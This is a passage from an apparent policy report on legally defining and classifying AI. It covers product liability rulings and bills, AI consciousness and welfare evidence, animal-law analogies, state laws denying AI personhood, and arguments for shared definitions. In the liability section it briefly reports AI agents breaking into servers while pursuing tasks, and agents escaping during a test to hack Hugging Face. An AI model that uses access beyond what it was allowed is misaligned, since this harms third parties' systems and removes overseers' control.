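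On 21 May 2025 the court let most of her case proceed. It held that the app is a product for her claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included characters programmed with human mannerisms and a failure to check users' ages. The court relied partly on a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product when its design had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. In a footnote, the court quoted the 2020 federal definition of AI, but it didn't use that definition to decide whether the app was a product.

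The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot, because training shapes every sentence it produces. The "uhm" that a character writes to seem nervous is a design feature, but it is also a word. The EU has a similar problem, because its directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice might be defective software or might just have supplied bad information. Orrin's payments are an easier case, because sending money isn't an idea or an expression.

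The court also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had first built the underlying model and had helped integrate it into the app. That claim would have failed if she had alleged only that the app's maker used technology similar to what Google had made public. The developer of an open-weight model supplies the component itself, so it is closer to a parts maker than to the author of a published paper. But if the developer never dealt with Pellworth, it took no part in the integration, and a customer would have to show that the model was defective when released.

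In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability in the U.S*, AI Laws takes the ruling as a sign that existing law can handle harms from AI without new doctrines. The ruling is decent evidence for that, but it comes from one trial court, which had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the point in this case. The trial court noted that a California state court had described Facebook as more like a service, while a federal court in California had treated particular features of social media as products. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this one give plaintiffs false hope.

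### "The AI did it"

California has a liability law that does define AI. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, a customer whose AI agent damaged someone else's files could not use this defense.

The argument that the law addresses has rarely come up. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no defendant who had used the argument successfully, but it did find an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian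 dollars.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature responded by stating that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the resulting prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law's definition of AI is close to the OECD's and just as broad, but the breadth does almost no harm here. If a company persuaded a court that its rule-based program wasn't AI, it would gain only the right to make an argument that judges would probably reject anyway.

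### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. It would make every AI system a "covered product", and it defines an AI system as "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that meets two loose conditions. Symbolic models and static methods can meet them, so the bill would cover most software, much as the EU directive does. The directive uses the word "software", which is clearer.

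Under the federal bill, a developer is liable if its lack of reasonable care causes harm or if it distributes an unreasonably dangerous product. "Design" includes fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors". A deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the product or deliberately misuses it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can claim from the deployer instead. That seems fair to victims, though it could be hard on a small firm that built its product on a foreign model. Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) has a similar rule for deployers who change a product. According to National Law Review, the federal bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

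Other proposals focus on people who never bought the product. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. The SAFE AI Act's clause on models' unintended actions against third parties must specify whose intention counts. If a customer tells an agent to get data from a competitor's website and the agent breaks in, the developer didn't intend the break-in, but the customer may have welcomed it.

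### Does liability need a category for AI?

There is a fairly strong case that a liability law can define AI more broadly than a safety law can. The definition in a safety law determines who must act before any harm occurs, so a loose one burdens thousands of harmless products. Under a liability law, a company is liable only if its product causes harm, and most of the programs that a broad definition covers never hurt anyone. A broad definition still costs companies money, since they buy insurance and change their products in anticipation of lawsuits, but it costs them much less than equally broad testing duties would.

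Supporters of a special category can reply that defects in AI are unusually hard to prove. In many American cases, the claimant has to describe a reasonable alternative design. An expert can sketch a safer ladder, but showing that a different training run would have produced a safer model might cost millions. This is a real problem, but the alternative design can often be a change outside the model. For example, Pellworth could have made Orrin ask for confirmation before any payment above $500, at very little cost. The EU's complexity test also helps claimants, and it is available for other products, such as when a patient blames a new medicine.

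Resolving the disagreement about products and services doesn't require an AI category either. A sentence stating that software is a product would settle most of it, and the remaining difficulty about advice and information also affects newspapers and maps.

The best argument for new rules is that existing law may not cover the harm AI agents do when they act on other people's property. If an agent breaks into a company's server while trying to finish a task, trespass and hacking laws usually require intent, which perhaps nobody had. The company could sue for negligence, but American courts usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Product liability may not help if the agent escaped during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face, because the developer hadn't yet put a product on the market.

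To fill this gap without defining an agent, legislators could make anyone who runs software liable if it enters another person's computer or account without permission and causes loss. The rule would also cover a badly written web crawler, but there seems to be little reason to treat the crawler's owner more leniently. Legislators would have to specify whether the developer or the customer runs a hosted agent, which is roughly the problem the SAFE AI Act and the CLAIM Act address.

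### Frontier status in liability bills

Some proposals do make liability depend on whether a model is at the frontier, but that classification could reduce a developer's liability in one state and increase it in another. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms if the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, without proof of negligence or a defect.

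A good reason to treat catastrophes separately is that a firm of Pellworth's size could not pay for a billion dollars of damage, so a rule that made it solely responsible would leave most victims with nothing. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts companies that integrate or deploy a model, while a frontier developer that releases its weights stays liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving derivative models. This is harsh on open-weight developers, but it puts the cost on a company that is more likely to have money or insurance.

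The Illinois bill is harder to defend because it would remove negligence claims for the worst harms from the most capable models in return for documents that give little evidence of whether the developer took care with a particular risk. Neither bill would affect liability for ordinary losses such as a wrong payment.

### Orrin misreads an invoice

Suppose a customer in Berlin buys Orrin in January 2027 and asks it to pay a repairman's bill for "48,50" euros, written with the German decimal comma. Orrin pays €4,850. The repairman should return the extra €4,801.50, but he has gone bankrupt.

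An expert runs a thousand German invoices through both versions of the model. The original misreads two, and Pellworth's version misreads seventy. Pellworth had further trained the model on mostly American invoices, in which a comma separates thousands, so the mistake traces to Pellworth. The expert could compare the two versions only because the original weights are public and Pellworth had to hand over its own.

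Orrin is a product under the new directive and Pellworth is its manufacturer, but the customer cannot recover under the directive because her loss is purely economic. She has to rely on her contract with Pellworth, and consumer law limits how far that contract can exclude her claim. She has no contract with the original developer, whose model read her kind of invoice correctly nearly every time.

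A customer in California who lost money on a French invoice would also do best with a contract claim, because the rule against recovering purely financial losses would probably defeat negligence and product liability claims. Pellworth couldn't argue in its defense that Orrin had acted autonomously in misreading the invoice, but it could argue that the customer was partly at fault, for instance for dismissing a warning about an unusually large payment.

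The AI LEAD Act would change more, because it counts financial injury as harm. The customer could sue Pellworth for careless fine-tuning, citing its failure to test Orrin on European invoices. The further training might not count as a "substantial modification" under the bill. That term covers only changes the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and developers who publish weights expect others to train them further. Pellworth would still be liable, because it designed and produced Orrin.

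The kind of loss matters a great deal in the EU and much less under the American bill.

| What Orrin does | EU product liability directive | AI LEAD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Sends €4,801.50 too much | Not covered, because the loss is purely economic | Covered as financial injury |
| Deletes a customer's family photos | Covered if the customer can't recover them free of charge | Probably covered as damage to property |
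| Deletes a company's sales records | Not covered, because the data are professional | Covered as financial injury |
| Orders the wrong medicine, which makes a customer ill | Covered as personal injury | Covered as illness |

Training compute isn't a factor in this analysis. Pellworth's model is a frontier model under California law, but the customers would have the same claims against the same company if training it had taken a thousandth of the computation. It also wouldn't have mattered to the customer in Berlin if Pellworth had trained the model enough to become the provider of a new one under the AI Act.

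Different facts about the mistake could change the result. If the original model had also misread seventy invoices, Pellworth would still owe its customer but would have a reason to seek a contribution from the original developer. If a defect in the original model had led Orrin to delete the photos, the customer could claim from both companies under the directive, unless the developer had supplied the model as free software outside any commercial activity.

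The AI Act's categories could still matter as evidence. If Orrin were high-risk and lacked the logging the Act requires for such systems, a court could presume it was defective. That would help the customer who lost the photos, but not the one who lost the money, because the directive doesn't cover her loss.

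## Classifying AI for welfare and legal status

In disputes over Orrin's mistakes, customers suffer the harm and companies pay for it. A legislator concerned with welfare or legal status has to ask whether Orrin itself can suffer harm, whether the law should protect it, and whether it could have rights or duties of its own, such as a right to own money or a duty to answer a lawsuit. The answers can differ for the same entity, though people often merge these questions into one argument about whether AI is "conscious" or "a person".

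*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* uses the philosophers' term "moral patient" for an entity that matters morally "in its own right, for its own sake". A laboratory mouse is plausibly a moral patient, but the main US law on animal research usually doesn't protect it and no American court treats it as a legal person. A company is a legal person that owns property and pays fines, though nobody thinks it feels pain. A newborn baby is both a moral patient and a legal person, but it can't sign a contract and nobody can sue it for negligence.

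The measures in safety laws are little help in deciding whether an AI system is a moral patient. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but most theories of consciousness concern how a system works inside. A honeybee has about a million neurons and may well feel something, while nobody suspects this of a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. Revenue describes the developer, not the model. Risk to humans is also a poor guide, since the smallpox virus is far more dangerous than a lamb, but only the lamb can suffer.

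### Evidence of consciousness and agency

A being is conscious if it has any subjective experience, and sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) suggests that many conscious AI agents would probably be sentient too, because an agent has to evaluate its actions and circumstances.

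*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, describes two routes by which an AI system might become a moral patient, consciousness and robust agency. A robust agent sets and pursues its own goals, based on its own beliefs and desires. A thermostat works towards a goal but is not a robust agent. The report describes the moral premise of the agency route as the more controversial one, since many philosophers think that nothing can be a moral patient without consciousness. A system with both properties would have a much stronger claim to being a moral patient.

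Researchers have turned theories about the human brain into checklists for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived fourteen "indicator properties" in 2023. Several come from global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. An assessor would look for specialised components working in parallel, a workspace too small to hold everything they produce, and a mechanism that sends the workspace's contents back to all of them. The researchers judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicator properties. In a 2025 follow-up, Butlin and colleagues use such indicators to adjust an estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious, which seems wiser than using them as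 a pass-fail test.

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a category closer to what legislators need, the "sentience candidate". A system qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An octopus meets both conditions because researchers know a fair amount about what injures and distresses it. A chatbot would probably fail the second even if someone put its chance of sentience at 10%, because nobody knows whether a long conversation, retraining or deletion would be bad for it. Birch puts systems that need more research before anyone can design protections in a separate category, "investigation priority".

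### Imitation and rival theories

Behaviour is decent evidence of feeling in animals. In one experiment, hermit crabs given small electric shocks were more likely to leave a poor shell than a good one, so they seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tried something similar with language models, using a game in which the option with the most points came with a penalty described as pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain became intense enough.

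This is much weaker evidence than the evidence from crabs, because the models were trained on countless descriptions of people avoiding pain and could have reproduced the pattern without feeling anything. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it has feelings is about as weak evidence as a claim to have them.

Looking inside the model avoids some of this difficulty. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. It couldn't have learned the answer from human writing, because Lindsey had chosen the concept. But a system might detect its own states without feeling them, much as a car detects low oil pressure. According to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*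 (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Anthropic researchers who found emotion-like structures that influence their model's behaviour cautioned in April 2026 that the findings don't show whether language models feel anything.

The theories also conflict. On a functionalist view, the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Others think consciousness requires biology. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware. Its supporters think that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run, but that a chip with a different design might have more. On this view, two copies of the same model weights could differ in moral status because they were on different chips.

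Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. Most of them study AI rather than consciousness, so the survey is weak evidence about whether this will happen, but better evidence that well-informed people don't consider the question settled.

### Counting the beings to protect

A welfare law would also have to specify what it protects. Suppose Pellworth has 3,000 customers and runs eight identical copies of its model on rented servers. Each customer's Orrin has its own memory, which Pellworth stores as text. When a customer sends a message, a server with spare capacity reads that memory and computes a reply while processing dozens of other customers' requests. The customer's next message may go to another server.

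There could be one Orrin (the model), eight (the running copies) or 3,000 (the personas with their separate memories). Someone might also count every conversation as a separate Orrin. If a law made it an offence to destroy a sentient AI, its effect would depend on which of these counted as the AI. Closing a customer's account would destroy a persona but leave the model intact. Switching off a server would end a running copy, though no customer would notice. If Pellworth moved the personas to a newer model and deleted the old one, it would destroy a model while every customer's Orrin appeared to carry on.

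Anthropic has taken precautions at more than one of these levels. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, which helps only if something in the conversation can suffer. That November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, which makes sense if a model's continued existence matters. Both measures required little enough that Anthropic could adopt them without deciding between the theories. A criminal law would need to be more definite, because people have to know which acts it prohibits.

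Counting AI systems is easier for legal status than for welfare. A state could give each AI system a registration number, as it does with companies, and the register would establish who owned a bank account, but not how many beings could suffer.

### Which animals count as "animals"

Animal law is the best available evidence of how legislators handle a category based on suffering. British law defines "animal" or "protected animal" in several ways, and the same creature can meet some definitions but not others.

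| Animal | Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Octopus | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Crab | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The 2006 act makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to vertebrates that people keep or control. The 1986 act requires licences for experiments that may cause pain. It covers all living vertebrates other than humans, and was later extended to cephalopods such as octopuses. It also protects chicks during the last third of their development in the egg, whereas the 2006 act excludes embryos. Much of this variation follows from what each law regulates, because laboratories experiment on late embryos and pet owners rarely deal with them.

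The 2022 act has the widest definition and the lightest duties. It creates a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered the effects of their policies on animals as sentient beings. Including crabs therefore means the government has to give them some thought, but it places no duties on restaurants. The act names the groups it covers, so Rost isn't quite right to praise this arrangement as an alternative to legislating which species qualify. But ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation, and the committee gives them regular advice.

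The purposes of these laws don't explain all the differences between them. An octopus has legal protection in a laboratory, but the 2006 act doesn't protect one in a restaurant's tank, although it can presumably suffer in both places. Ministers can extend that act to an invertebrate if scientific evidence satisfies them that it can experience pain or suffering. In 2021 a review of more than 300 studies, led by Birch, found strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and in many crabs and their relatives. The government accepted this finding for the 2022 act but didn't use its power to extend the 2006 act. The reason looks more like reluctance to impose duties on people than doubt that octopuses can suffer.

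The American rule is harder to defend. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers hamsters, guinea pigs and rabbits in laboratories, but since 2002 its definition of "animal" has excluded rats and mice bred for research. Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian, estimated in 2021 that rats and mice make up more than 99% of the mammals in American laboratories. Critics call the exclusion arbitrary because nobody has shown that a mouse suffers less than a hamster. Its defenders have mostly pointed to the cost of regulating so many animals. A separate policy protects mice in research that the Public Health Service funds, so mice from the same litter can have different protection depending on who funds the research.

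Cost is a legitimate reason to limit a legal duty, but a poor reason to exclude mice from the legal definition of an animal. If Congress had kept mice in the definition and exempted laboratories from the expensive rules, the cheap ones could still have applied. Laboratories don't have to include these mice in their annual reports to the Agriculture Department, which is why Carbone had to estimate their number. A similar lack of information could arise with AI. A legislature that didn't want to impose expensive duties on every chatbot company could limit the duties and leave the question of sentience open, so that officials could still collect evidence about it.

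### Personhood as a bundle

Most animal protection works without legal personhood. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Idaho and Utah require people to give animals food and water and forbid torturing them, with exceptions for farming and research. Utah also allows people to leave money in trust for a pet. American judges have nevertheless refused every request to recognise an animal as a person.

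This is awkward for the traditional theory, on which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. If a ban on cruelty gives a dog a right, the dog is already a legal person. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki avoids this result by treating personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents". These can be passive, such as protection of one's life and the capacity to own property, or active, such as making contracts and being liable for harm. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. A baby counts as a person because it has most of the passive incidents, while a dog has too few of either kind.

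*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society finds it useful to attach to an entity, and different authorities could offer different bundles. One of its examples, a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" for an AI agent with goals, would have rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself.

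The practical case for such a bundle is accountability. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that property and contracts would let the legal system hold advanced AI systems to account. Conscious or not, an agent that needed money or computing power for its goals would have something to lose if it broke the law. This might work, but nobody has tested whether fines would change an AI's behaviour. A company could also give an agent $1,000, let it cause a million dollars of damage and leave the victims to sue the agent. Compulsory insurance would reduce that problem, but so would keeping the company liable.

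The parts of the bundle may also be harder to separate than the theory suggests. Liebman notes that an AI that had to pay damages would probably need the right to own property, and one that faced criminal charges might need due process. AI Frontiers warns that owning property could help an AI system gather wealth and influence. This risk is greater because AI systems are easy to copy. If each copy could vote, a company could quickly create a large number of voters.

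Usefulness is also the wrong standard for welfare. If an AI system could suffer, it would deserve some protection even if protecting it were inconvenient. The results can be grim when those in power choose the bundle for their own convenience. American courts held enslaved people criminally responsible while the law treated them as property, so they had the burdens of personhood and almost none of its protections. The bundle view describes well how legal status works, but it needs a separate account of who is owed what.

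### Laws that deny AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it isn't conscious, or do something closely related. AI Frontiers counts four that have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota's inclusion is doubtful because, as Liebman explains, its legislature removed the prohibition from the bill and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code.

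| State and bill | How it defines AI | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | No definition | Denies personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| Utah HB 249 | No definition | Forbids courts, agencies and lawmakers to grant or recognise personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee SB 837 | No definition, but it also lists algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine | Excludes all of these from the word "person" in the state's code | Enacted in April 2026 |
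| Ohio HB 469 | Any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood, marriage, company office and property | In a House committee, with three hearings and no recorded vote by August 2026 |

AI was an afterthought in the early laws. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, was responding to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and gave legislators examples such as an orangutan in Florida and a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that arguably included humans and corporations. A replacement bill a week later added the word "nonhuman" and a sentence protecting companies. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines "land" and "body of water" but not "artificial intelligence". The Nonhuman Rights Project,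 an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, and a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

Newer bills are about AI itself. Tennessee's sponsors mentioned robot chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The House vote was 93 to 2, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the four laws AI Frontiers counted that September. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin, like Ohio's, would have denied AI legal status and declared it nonsentient or not conscious.

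The sponsors' most practical motive is to stop companies from blaming their software. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible for harm and void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. But a legislature can achieve this without mentioning sentience, as California did when it barred the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Child safety is a weaker reason. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post by researchers who studied all the bills, expresses doubt that declaring a chatbot a non-person would stop a child from becoming attached to it.

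### What a broad definition settles

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* uses one definition of AI for both liability and sentience. The definition covers systems that work by "rules-based logic, or other computational methods", so it includes a chess program. It also applies whether or not people call the system a superintelligence. This breadth does little harm in the liability clauses, but the bill also declares everything within the definition nonsentient "for all purposes". That is surely true of the chess program, but the declaration would apply equally to a future computer simulation of an entire human brain, which many functionalists would expect to be conscious.

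Classifying AI for narrower purposes would lead to narrower legal wording. If Ohio's legislators are worried about marriage, office and property, the bill's separate clauses on each would work just as well without the declaration that AI systems are non-sentient. That declaration is a factual claim that no hearing could establish. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient" and has cited the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. That may be a sincere reason to believe the claim, but it isn't evidence that officials could check or revise.

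Undefined terms can cause the opposite problem. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer that contains living human neurons grown on a chip. It is hard to say whether this computer is artificial intelligence, an inanimate object or neither under Utah's law. If consciousness requires biology, such devices may eventually be better candidates for it than any chatbot.

The bans on personhood are easier to defend than the declarations about sentience. They leave a decision with enormous consequences to elected legislators instead of a single judge. A later legislature can repeal them, so Rost's claim that they close the question permanently is too strong, though none of them requires anyone to revisit the question. The bans also leave some room for welfare laws, since Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals but still protect them.

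It is unclear how much room these bans leave. Liebman asks what a ban on "personhood" forbids if personhood is a bundle of incidents. It can't forbid every incident, because animals in both states already have some. If it forbids only the complete set, it does very little, since even a baby lacks the complete set. If it forbids granting enough incidents to make something a person, nobody knows how many that is. A judge in Utah might have to decide whether a rule against deleting a sentient AI gave it enough rights to count as a person. Legislators could avoid this by naming the powers they want to withhold, such as voting or holding a bank account.

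### Orrin's status

Orrin is not a legal person anywhere Pellworth sells it. In Utah it can still be an electronic agent, because the rights and duties under its bookings belong to the customer. Tennessee's law excludes software from the meaning of "person", so a court there wouldn't have to decide whether Orrin is AI. If Ohio's bill passed, Orrin and every later version of it would also be nonsentient by law.

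Whether Orrin can suffer harm is a separate question. It makes plans and keeps notes about its customers, which is slight evidence of agency. But if it told a customer that it dreaded losing those notes, the statement would mostly reflect how Pellworth had trained its persona. On present evidence, it isn't a sentience candidate in Birch's sense, because nobody could say what would count as treating it badly. It might still reasonably be an investigation priority. Researchers can examine the original model, whose weights are public, but they need Pellworth's permission to examine the version that customers use.

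Suppose Pellworth moves Orrin to a small distilled model to save money and keeps each customer's persona and memory. The new model would fall outside California's frontier category, but Orrin's legal status in Utah and Tennessee would stay the same. Orrin has survived the change if the persona is what matters morally, but if the model is what matters, Pellworth has replaced Orrin with a different system under the same name.

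## Choosing between one definition, several, and a shared core

Pellworth's lawyer has now classified Orrin under about a dozen legal tests, and hardly any two of them depend on the same facts. It would save lawyers time if legislators agreed on one definition of AI and used it everywhere. Many people in government and industry want them to, for that reason and others.

### The case for one definition

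A company needs to know whether a law covers its product before paying to build it. If ten laws share a definition, a single court ruling could settle whether rule-based programs meet it for all ten, whereas separate definitions would require ten rulings, some of which may never come. Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that American innovators "will need regulatory clarity and certainty".

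Checking several definitions also costs money, and the burden is greatest for small firms. Suppose Pellworth releases four new versions of Orrin a year and has to check each one against eight definitions, and that each check takes $5,000 worth of lawyers' and engineers' time. That comes to $160,000 a year, or 0.4% of its revenue. A company a thousand times larger would pay about the same amount, a negligible share of its revenue. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that he says is especially hard on start-ups. Kratsios has urged Congress to adopt a single national rule book, according to Scientific American, and Fox News reports that the White House has since outlined a "consistent" national standard.

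The OECD argues for a shared definition across countries. In its 2019 recommendation, it called for "a stable policy environment", and 48 countries endorsed the accompanying definition. Regulators who share a definition can more easily rely on each other's tests and warn each other about the same products. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, recommended the OECD's wording to South Korea in 2023. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nathan Walker writes that this kind of definition has had widespread industry support, while Margaret Mitchell has not come across anyone in industry who uses the current version. They may both be right, since trade associations lobby for definitions that engineers rarely need.

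A common definition also makes figures comparable. Mark Dalton notes in the handbook that the 2018 defence definition let the Pentagon track AI spending across its whole budget. Researchers who want to know whether AI accidents are becoming more common would need the states to count the same things.

Finally, companies can exploit differences between definitions. A vendor might tell one regulator that its product follows rules and another that it learns from experience. With one definition, the vendor would have to give both regulators the same answer.

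### How far these arguments go

Most of this supports using one definition in many places, which is different from using one definition for many purposes. The complaint about a patchwork is that fifty states regulate the same thing in fifty ways. A national rule book could end that and still have separate chapters on testing models and on hiring software, each with its own category. Even the December order separates state laws by purpose. It directs Kratsios and David Sacks to recommend a uniform federal framework that would leave alone state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI. AIP, a physics institute that covers science policy, reports that Kratsios stressed the limits on preemption at the January hearing. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the order unconstitutional. She considered some of California's laws appropriate but thought its governor had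 been right to veto other bills.

Companies can face different duties under a shared definition, as they do in California, New York and Illinois, which now define a frontier model in the same way. The shared definition saves a developer the cost of classifying its model three times, but classification is probably the cheapest part of compliance.

A shared definition does not guarantee certainty either. Ten laws that use the word "infers" are all subject to the same dispute over what it means. A ruling on one law settles the meaning for the rest only if other courts apply it to them, and in *Duke Energy* the Supreme Court let an agency interpret one definition in two ways.

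The argument about data is better, but it mainly supports common measurements. Regulators could record training compute, revenue, uses and incidents on the same form and still set their own thresholds. The Pentagon's figures also show a weakness of counting with a very broad definition. If offices relabel conventional software as AI to attract money, some of the recorded growth in AI spending comes from the relabelling.

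A shared definition closes gaps between laws, but any gap in the definition itself appears in every law that uses it. New York gave up its rule on distilled models to match California, so a developer who finds a way around California's definition can now avoid New York's too. A common definition also makes each phrase more valuable to lobbyists, because they need to win only once. But a consumer group with three employees can more easily follow one bill than fifty.

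The main reason to have several definitions is that wrongly including or excluding a product has different consequences under different laws. Suppose there are 10,000 AI products on the market, of which 20 are dangerous. A broad definition covers all 10,000, and a narrow one covers 100, including 15 of the dangerous ones. If the law requires $100,000 worth of testing for each product, the broad definition costs companies $1 billion and the narrow one costs $10 million. That saving might justify missing five dangerous products. If the law only makes sellers pay for harm, the broad definition costs sellers of the other 9,980 products fairly little, while the narrow one leaves the victims of five dangerous products without a claim. A single definition would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two laws.

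### How definitions get reused

Drafters often don't make this choice deliberately. The handbook, which draws on conversations with legislative staff, reports "striking repetition" in definitions, even in laws with very different goals. Drafters copy a definition whole, change it slightly or combine it with another. They often can't see which assumptions came with it or which companion terms they have left behind.

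Congress wrote the 2018 defence definition to help the Pentagon plan, budget and coordinate. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 introduced a new definition based on the OECD's, which Walker describes as an attempt to unify the federal government's approach. Yet in 2022 Congress went back to the defence definition in the Advancing American AI Act, for a largely different purpose. That act requires federal agencies to list the ways they use AI, and one of its aims is to protect people's privacy and civil liberties when agencies buy and use it.

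The borrowed wording caused several problems. One part of the definition covers systems that work "without significant human oversight", but Congress never specified how much oversight is significant. This hardly matters for a budget request, but it matters more when an official has to decide whether to list a program whose results a clerk glances at before sending them out. Another part covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". That criterion depends on what the designer intended and has no bearing on whether the system treats an applicant for benefits fairly.

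The definition's breadth carried over too, and officials have had to narrow it. Congress added a companion term, "artificial intelligence system", which excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. The White House budget office used the 2018 definition again in an April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, but excluded software that follows only human-defined rules. This exclusion spares agencies a lot of paperwork, but a program that wrongly refuses someone benefits may fall outside the memorandum's safeguards because people wrote all its rules.

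Walker calls these references to the 2018 definition incorrect, which is a little strong, since Congress never repealed it and the budget office had to carry out the 2022 act. But the result is untidy, because the same memorandum also carried out an order that President Trump signed in January 2025, and that order uses the 2020 definition (Federal Register, 2025). The 2018 definition may even suit AI agents better, since the 2020 one refers to "human-defined objectives" and, as Walker points out, agents increasingly set some of their own.

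### Executive Order 14434

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the resulting order cites no other consultation. Trump signed it on 29 September as Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026).

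Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. Under the order, SI covers whatever the 2020 statute defines as AI. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

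The National Institute of Standards and Technology has already renamed its main web page on the subject, which went online in 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", because that document predates the order. Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all. For Pellworth this would be a small nuisance. If a federal customer's form used the term SI and Pellworth's standard contract used AI, Pellworth's lawyer could add a sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing.

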